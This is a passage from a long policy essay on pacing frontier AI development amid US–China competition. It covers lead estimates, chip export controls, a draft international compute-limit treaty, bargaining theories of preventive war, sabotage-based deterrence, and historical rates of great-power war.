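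The review covered only one company and ended before the November delay. It also could not show how fast Anthropic would have moved without its earlier pauses. Even a complete six-week stop might be hard to detect, because a company progressing at 1.9 times its old rate would still average about 1.7 times that rate over the year, which is within METR's margin of error. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, so the effect of its delay should be even smaller.

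Other developers continued to release models. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. On 4 November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored less than a point below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Companies may have trained these models before the autumn calls to slow down, so the releases don't prove that nobody has slowed since. Amodei's proposed law would not apply to Moonshot, and he also wants controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centers.

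## Whether one great power can slow down alone, and what two could agree

The most common objection to slowing down is that if American laboratories hold back and Chinese ones don't, the Chinese will overtake them. American law doesn't bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot. How soon they would overtake the Americans depends on the size of the American lead and on how much Chinese companies rely on American work to keep up.

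### How large the lead is

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, finds an average gap of about seven months between public releases. The true gap is probably wider, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to account for this difference.

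ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be about 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow. The calculation starts with the Institute for Progress's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute also estimates that Chinese companies recover about six and a half months of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. ChinaTalk thinks followers gain slightly more, because they can also buy training data cheaply a few months later, read American research and steal secrets.

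The numbers are consistent, since 13 minus 6.5 is close to the gap that Epoch observes. But they would be equally consistent if Chinese engineers had recovered the same six months by inventing more efficient methods, in which case an American slowdown would not slow China at all. ChinaTalk replies that there is no obvious reason why companies with few chips would find better methods faster than companies with many, which can run more experiments.

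Recent events give that reply some support. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* says that Z.ai, one of the companies Anthropic named, has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. Moonshot, which Anthropic also named, attributes the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to design changes.

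Other estimates of the lead range from almost nothing to two years. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that President Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and that some people said two. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power is worth one to two years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra on one index, which would suggest almost no lead, but GPT-6 Astra was no longer OpenAI's newest model by the end of November.

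Some predictions that China will catch up are consistent with American companies keeping their lead. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, answered that it wouldn't take that long, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Matching a June model the following January would still leave Chinese companies seven months behind, about the lag Epoch already finds, unless American companies made no progress in the meantime.

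### What a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or on automated research to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives a 13-month lead and every doubling contributes equally, each doubling adds about three months, so American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

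Larger cuts are riskier. Giving up three-quarters would reduce the 13 months to six and a half. If Chinese companies could still recover six and a half months by following, the lead would be gone, but if they always recover half, about three months would remain. Under a fixed cap, Chinese computing power can keep growing until it reaches the cap. The United States could probably keep its lead if it made a modest cut alone, but not under a permanent cap that China ignored.

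Release delays have a different effect. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies match each American model nine months after its completion, and that the American company normally releases it two months after completion but now waits another six. If Chinese companies depend entirely on copying released models, they fall 15 months behind. If they don't copy at all, they stay nine months behind the best American model but only one month behind the best one on sale. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the gap between the two countries' best models, released or not, and perhaps widen it. Its case is strongest for military power, which depends on the models a government can use, and weaker for revenue, because customers can buy only what is on sale.

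ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might be able to regulate without a Chinese agreement. This is plausible for a slowdown of several months, or for rules that barely slow development, but Lifland thinks the safety work needs many years. A mistake also does more harm when progress is faster. A seven-month lag leaves a follower with less than half the leader's capability if capability doubles every 180 days, but with less than a hundredth if it doubles every 30 days. At the faster rate, falling even a few months behind could be very dangerous.

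Astral Codex Ten argues that China plans to stay a year or two behind in AI models and win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting faster than America does. This is a reasonable worry about American factories and armed forces, but it is a weak reason to train larger models sooner.

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be and getting no clear answer. People who are shown an American lead in models often point to some other Chinese advantage, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and Chinese laboratories lack advanced chips. Qian may underestimate how much factories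 and armies matter in a long rivalry, but she is right that a slowdown conditional on a "safe" lead will never start if nobody says how large that lead must be.

### Buying time with export controls

The United States tries to lengthen its lead by keeping advanced chips from China. It introduced export controls in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped Chinese companies from ordering Nvidia's best chips through overseas affiliates. Many of these companies then rented computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centers to get an American license before renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. On 1 December the Commerce Department gave some existing operators until 17 February to get permission, as VOA's *US curbs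 on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported.

The rule could hurt some companies badly. Moonshot, which rents most of its computing power from overseas providers, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access abroad, according to The Business Times. The effect on China as a whole may be smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost both, the American lead would grow by less than three months, by the same arithmetic of doublings. This calculation is rough, but anyone who thinks American companies can give up half their chips with little delay should expect the same of Chinese companies.

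Amodei wants a larger lead so that democracies have room to slow down. But officials in Washington talk about staying ahead. When Trump boasted of the lead in September, he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Export controls can make a slowdown less risky, but they don't slow American AI development by themselves.

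America's chip controls also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips. China has in effect blocked imports of the H200, the best Nvidia chip it can legally buy, to encourage companies to use domestic ones. Replacing Nvidia will be difficult. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

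Controls can also make China more hostile. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and China dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead can make the leader less careful if it raises enmity enough. An independent Chinese chip industry would also make a later agreement harder to check, because inspectors could no longer track most new chips through a few foreign suppliers. But Xi wants looser controls, so the United States could offer to loosen them in exchange for inspections. Controls are more useful for gaining a year or two than as a permanent policy.

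### What an agreement would need

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missile launchers. An AI model's capability is hard to count, but a treaty could limit chips, which are physical objects and are needed by the thousands to train a frontier model. An agreement also needs a way for each side to check the other's compliance, and a response that deters cheating.

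The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

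| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing power to train as the upper limit allows, so the agreement would prohibit anyone from training a model on that scale again. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

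Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and have continuing physical access to large data centers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

Some arithmetic shows why the chip limit is so low. If each H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about five years to reach the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A hidden group of sixteen chips could therefore easily enter the range that is supposed to be monitored. A hundred such groups could reach the upper limit in 18 days if they could share results quickly enough. The chip limit makes a forbidden training run hard to hide, but inspectors would still have to look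 for networks of small sites.

Like any limit on training compute, these thresholds become less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train could be matched in four years with only slightly more compute than the lower threshold. They would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, and check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. They think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

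The research ban is the hardest part to defend, partly because violations could be hard to detect. A new algorithm can fit in a notebook, and the Soviet Union hid the scale of a germ weapons program that employed about as many people. The ban would also put scientists under surveillance. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that a race would probably leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which they think is much worse for liberty. This argument for surveillance is weaker for anyone who doubts that superintelligence is close or that those few people could control it well enough to use it.

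Training has also changed in ways that make chips harder to monitor. Qian cites an estimate that later stages of training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. In much of this work, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, so the chips spend a lot of their time generating answers, as they do when serving customers. The draft relies on inspectors telling training apart from serving customers. Scher and colleagues accept that such changes could weaken their plan if governments wait too long.

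Violators would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could try to disrupt the violator's project, which could start a war. The agreement would also restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect a deal between the United States and China to last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

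Whether the threat deters cheating depends partly on how long a secret project takes. If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance of exposing a project each month, a two-year project would stay hidden only 8% of the time, but a six-month project would stay hidden 53% of the time. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running, which preserves the benefits of AI but shortens the time a cheater needs. Destroying the chips and factories could lengthen that time to a decade or more, but few governments would consider such a loss.

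Inspections also risk exposing commercial and military secrets, a problem that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency, which would be worth doing even for people who reject the decades-long halt.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they announced no agreement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered a decision that neither president wanted to delegate to AI, and it had no means of verification.

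In 2025 Xi promoted a world AI organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that could set rules for the technology. The United States had already rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies, as Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reported.

The two governments went further at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue was due in November. The White House described the same arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. During the visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship'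 with Xi* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but said people had to watch it carefully. It is unclear whether officials held the separate AI exchange due that month.

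AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covered an interview that Bessent gave the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he also described the understanding as applying to "major" military actions, which is much narrower. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work. A commander who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little real control over it.

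Their armed forces are also talking. Defense officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, but a memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). On 1 December, the day the Commerce Department issued its guidance on the new chip rule, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said that the United States wanted strategic stability. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

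### Why an incident channel is easier than a speed limit

An incident channel requires much less of a government than a pacing agreement does. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick call could persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. Both countries would benefit, and neither would have to slow down. A pacing agreement would require each to give up an advantage and trust that the other had done the same.

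Even the channel needs rules and staff that the September announcements did not describe. Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff to do it. Reporting an accident could also reveal what a secret model can do, so a government might stay silent when the warning would be most useful.

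Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thinks the September summit may have gone about as far as relations allow. China is behind, but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to freeze the American lead. The United States has little reason to accept limits it thinks China would evade. Talks about incidents could build some of the trust and expertise that a pacing agreement would need, but they could also continue for years without producing one. Washington and Moscow agreed to a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and by then the Soviet force had grown many times over.

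## How a shift in technology can lead to war

A government that expects a new technology to make its rival much stronger can try to keep up, negotiate, or attack while it still has the advantage. Political scientists have studied the third option for decades, and their work now shapes the debate about whether the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects.

### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

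War destroys things that both sides want, so in principle they should always be able to find a better deal. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger state has a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state expects 0.6 from war and the weaker one 0.2. Any division that gives the stronger state between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops them from agreeing on one.

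He thought secrecy was part of the answer. Each state knows its own strength better than its rival does and has a reason to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's army was better than most Russian leaders believed. Japan would have achieved nothing by announcing this, because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

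The rest of his answer was the commitment problem. Two states may know everything about each other and still fail to agree, because one of them will later have the power to break the deal and a reason to do it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that some wars are hard to explain without this problem. If Britain's only difficulty in the 1930s had been uncertainty about what Hitler wanted, learning more should have made a settlement easier. British leaders did learn more, but by 1939 they were more willing to fight.

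### A bargain that the stronger state will break

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner gets both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 in the war. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning today, but its rival is developing a weapon that will change the odds by tomorrow. The table shows what the declining state can expect.

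| | If its chance falls to 20% | If its chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 |
| Peace: the most it can get today | 1 | 1 |
| Peace: what it can get tomorrow | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Peace in total | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Tomorrow the rising state will offer only as much as the declining state could get by fighting then. So if the declining state's chance of winning is going to fall to 20%, it attacks today, even if its rival offers it everything at stake today.

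Both states would do better to divide each prize 70–30. The declining state would get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 from war. The rising state might sincerely promise this split, but tomorrow it could demand 0.9 of that day's prize, and the declining state would gain nothing by refusing. The declining state therefore cannot rely on the promise today. If its chance of winning a war falls only to 50%, the rising state can keep the peace by giving it at least 0.9 of today's prize. If the chance falls below 40%, even the whole of today's prize is not enough.

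Nobody in this example is misinformed or planning a later attack. Fearon stressed that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. He gave the 1991 Gulf War as an example. An Iraq that dominated the oil market would have had a great deal of leverage over the United States, even though it was never going to invade.

Powell found that, more generally, bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. If a war would permanently destroy a tenth of everything at stake, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present, then a fall in one state's power of more than about 11 percentage points in one period leads to war. A fall of 50 points all at once would therefore lead to war, but if the same fall happened in five steps of 10, the states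 could still reach a bargain at every step. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift is large enough to make war worthwhile.

Slower shifts are therefore safer, at least in the model. Sharing the technology is safer too, since a state that gets the new weapon at the same time as its rival doesn't decline. The sharing has to happen early, because a promise to share later is as hard to enforce as any other promise. But a slow shift also lasts longer, which gives the two states more time to stumble into a crisis over something else.

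Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than the fear of a surprise attack. He quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But leaders who want a war have good reason to call it preventive, and a list of wars leaves out the shifts in power that did not lead to war.

### The American monopoly

The most important shift in technology that did not lead to war was the end of the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. A few months after Hiroshima, General Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote that a truly realistic country would let only firm allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's means of making them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control.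 In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace. President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast a few days later.

This case seems to count against the theory, since a huge shift in power was coming and the declining state, the United States, did not attack. Part of the explanation is that the war would have been very destructive. In 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the Air Force's war plan and concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. The shift was also slower than it looked, because the Soviet Union did not have an arsenal when it tested its first bomb in 1949, and the American lead in bombs kept growing for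 several years afterward. Before the test, the CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the United States seemed to have more time.

These reasons fit Powell's condition, though anyone can rescue a theory of war by deciding afterwards that the losses from a war would have been too great. The Harmon report is useful because it predates the Soviet test. Moral objections, which the two-period example leaves out, also mattered. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of 1950, observed that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

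The temptation to start a preventive war lasted for years. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that a permanent arms race might force the country to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. His administration ruled out preventive war the next year, but his letter shows that people can use concern for the long-run future to argue for war as well as for caution.

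### Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that the Israeli government believed would produce plutonium for bombs. The conditions were close to those in which the theory predicts an attack. An Iraqi bomb would have caused a large, sudden shift in power. Israel could attack with little force and little risk of retaliation, because the target was one building and Iraq was already at war with Iran. Israel also faced a deadline, because bombing the reactor after it started running could have spread radioactive material over the area.

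Domestic politics may have contributed to the raid. Israel was three weeks from an election, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, feared that his opponent would not order it. Powell shows that a ruling faction can prefer to fight if victory would help it stay in power, even when the state as a whole would be better off bargaining.

It is much less certain whether the raid worked. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources, concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no firm plan to build a bomb. After the raid, Saddam Hussein began a secret program to enrich uranium. It employed thousands of people by 1991, when the Gulf War and later inspections ended it. If she is right, Israel delayed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a strong reason to take another that was easier to hide.

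### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a similar temptation over AI. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data. They think a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it would dominate even nuclear powers. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use the system peacefully, so they would try to sabotage the project before it succeeded. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they ask American readers to imagine that China is about to gain sole control of superintelligence.

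They want governments to turn this impulse into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that made a bid for dominance would expect its rivals' responses to escalate from spying and covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such attacks are feasible because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and because security at most laboratories is lax. They compare the idea to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb.

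Sabotage could replace war in the two-period example. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 20% if its rival's project succeeds, but stay at 70% if sabotage stops the project. If sabotage works half the time, the declining state expects 0.35 tomorrow instead of 0.1. Peace is then worth up to 1.35, slightly more than the 1.3 it would get from war. Any success rate above 40% can make peace the better choice, if sabotage costs nothing and doesn't start a war itself.

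Researchers at RAND doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI program would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr writes that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. He suggests mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state would lose roughly as much by giving in as by being attacked, since it would lose its AI program either way. If sabotage works 60% of the time, a state that ignores the threat still has a 40% chance of success, while one that gives in has none.

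Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protecting its data centers, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They make a reasonable case that sabotage can cause delay, but they concede much of the objection to sabotage as a deterrent.

A threat also needs a trigger, and Hendrycks and Khoja propose full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that this could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. A harder problem is that companies may reach full autonomy gradually. Anthropic already relies heavily on AI for its research, and two governments could easily disagree about when people had stopped controlling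 the research.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM also depends on rivals observing each other's progress, which is harder than its supporters admit. A state could attack needlessly if it overestimates its rival's progress, or too late if it underestimates it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this is dangerous, but say that any race to superintelligence would have the same problem without MAIM. This is partly why they want verification, and they think governments will accept inspections more readily when the alternative is sabotage.

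Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) concede that rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperation. A country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. Most critics of MAIM do not reject this diagnosis.

### Three risks of an AI race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the United States should avoid provoking a race with China. The simplest of the three dangers they describe is that the United States could lose, since at most one side can win. They also see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence yet. China has not adopted the secrecy that surrounded the early nuclear programs, and they suspect that American technology companies have exaggerated the threat, as earlier lobbies exaggerated other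 threats. If China is not racing, an American push for superintelligence could prompt it to start. The weakness of this argument is that a secret Chinese project would leave little public evidence.

AI could also lead to war. Governments may give it more control over their weapons, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis. Both sides might expect to win, because AI is hard to count and a hidden cyberattack could cripple an army without its commanders knowing. This is Fearon's secrecy problem. His commitment problem arises if one side believes the other is about to gain a decisive advantage.

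Rendall and colleagues are nevertheless unsure that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's program, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear power because of what looks like ordinary computing. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and runaway progress in a rival's AI, if visible, might look at least as threatening. The two countries could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, even if neither plans to attack the other's data centers.

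The third danger is that people lose control of the AI. A race makes developers less careful, as in the formal models, and makes it harder for rivals to work on safety together. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They recommend publishing solutions to safety problems, since no country gains when its rival loses control. In the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorized nuclear launches.

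Reducing one of these risks can increase another. If politicians keep dismissing superintelligence, they are less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to pay for safety. If campaigners persuade them that it could decide the fate of nations, they may become more likely to do both. Speed involves a similar tradeoff. In her essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable. A quick transition would shorten the period in which nobody knows who is ahead. But it would also concentrate the shift in power into fewer years, which makes the commitment problem worse.

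AI might eventually ease that problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems could help monitor arms control agreements and might even let states make promises they cannot break. For now, states would have to get through the dangerous period without them.

### Whether AI will shift power that fast

All these arguments for preventive war assume that one country could get a large advantage quickly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it through the whole economy, and that this takes decades. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920.

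Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought better machinery to many industries. In the 1980s, Japan overtook American companies in several branches of electronics, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. Japan fell behind because American businesses adopted computers more widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly recommends that the United States prepare for a long effort to spread AI instead of a short race to invent it.

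If Ding is right about AI, power will shift in small steps, and Powell's condition for war is unlikely to hold. Sabotage would also be nearly useless, because destroying a data center would not change how a million engineers work. But Ding's evidence comes from only three revolutions and concerns economic strength over decades. The atomic bomb changed the military balance within weeks of its first test, without having to spread through an economy. Advanced AI might also do much of the engineering that used to make diffusion slow, although Fearon points out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. And a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead next year has the same reason to attack even if it is wrong.

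### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The most frightening possibility is that AI makes a country's nuclear weapons useless. It might find submarines and mobile missile launchers so that an attacker could destroy them all at once, or run a missile defense that stops every missile. A country without such AI would then be defenseless against a rival that had it.

The attacker's strike would have to be nearly perfect. Suppose a state hides its weapons in 100 places, and its rival has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Fearon argues that the defender could also take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Decoys are cheap, for example, and the defender can use AI to hide its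 weapons.

This arithmetic is weakest in assuming that the weapons would fail independently. A cyberattack that cut the links between commanders and their forces could disable most of them together. Rendall and colleagues also criticize Fearon for doubting that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. They reply that people could not conceive of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. This is a fair reason to keep the possibility open, but it doesn't make it likely. Any government planning a disarming strike would have to trust a system that nobody could test in advance, and would lose its own cities if the system failed.

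Even unjustified fear could do a lot of harm. A government that worried about losing its weapons in a first strike might prepare to launch them at the first warning, or let a machine decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as the Dead Hand, for use if an attack killed its leaders. Such measures make a disarming strike harder, but they also make an accidental war more likely.

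In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja instead advise states not to protect their projects so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. Which advice is better depends on how much power the first superintelligence would bring. If the advantage would be modest, data centers that can survive an attack ease tensions on all sides. If it would be decisive, a rival that sees the defenses going up has reason to attack before they are finished, as Israel bombed Iraq's reactor before it could start operating.

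## How likely great-power war is, and how large it could be

Theories of war explain why a state might attack a rising rival, but not how often states do. The best evidence for that is the historical record. No two great powers have fought each other since 1953, or since 1945 if the Korean War doesn't count. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace", and scholars disagree about whether it reflects a lasting change or luck.

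### Counting the wars

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the decline of war is real. Taking the rate of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 as his baseline, he put the chance of 65 years with only one such war, in Korea, at one in a thousand. But in *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller calculated that 70 years of peace had a 24% chance of happening even if the risk of war had not changed, and that peace would have to last about 150 years to rule out luck.

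Braumoeller and Pinker both relied mainly on the same catalogue of wars, by the political scientist Jack Levy, but they probably counted different kinds of wars. Braumoeller assumed about two wars a century. Stephen Clare's *Great power conflict*, written for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, explains that Levy's catalogue yields that rate only for general wars, which involve at least two-thirds of the great powers and kill more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. Pinker's figure of one in a thousand implies a war about every seven years, which makes sense only if he included much smaller wars.

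If wars begin at random about once in 50 years, the chance of 81 years without one is e^(−81/50), or about 20%. The table gives the chance for other rates, along with the chance of at most one war, which is the right comparison if the Korean War counts as a great-power war. The table's middle rate is based on the roughly eight wars between great powers from 1815 to 1945.

| Average rate before 1945 | No war in 81 years | At most one war in 81 years |
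|---|---|---|
| One every 50 years (general wars) | 20% | 52% |
| One every 16 years (all great-power wars, 1815–1945) | 0.6% | 4% |
| One every 7 years (all great-power wars, 1495–1945) | Under 0.01% | 0.01% |

American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for almost three years, and Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones. It is unclear whether China, which was poor and had just come out of a civil war, was a great power in 1950. Adding Korea to the list would not by itself settle the argument, because the baseline has to follow the same rule. Levy's ten general wars end with the Second World War, so anyone who counts Korea should also count smaller wars before 1945 and use one of the lower rows.

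The record is therefore fairly good evidence that great powers now fight each other less often, but very weak evidence that the largest wars have become less likely. The decline in frequency began long before 1945, since great-power wars were already much rarer after 1815 than in earlier centuries.

### Clauset's test

In the 1940s, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that wars begin at random at a constant rate, and that their sizes follow a fixed pattern in which huge wars are rare but still expected. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), using the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003.

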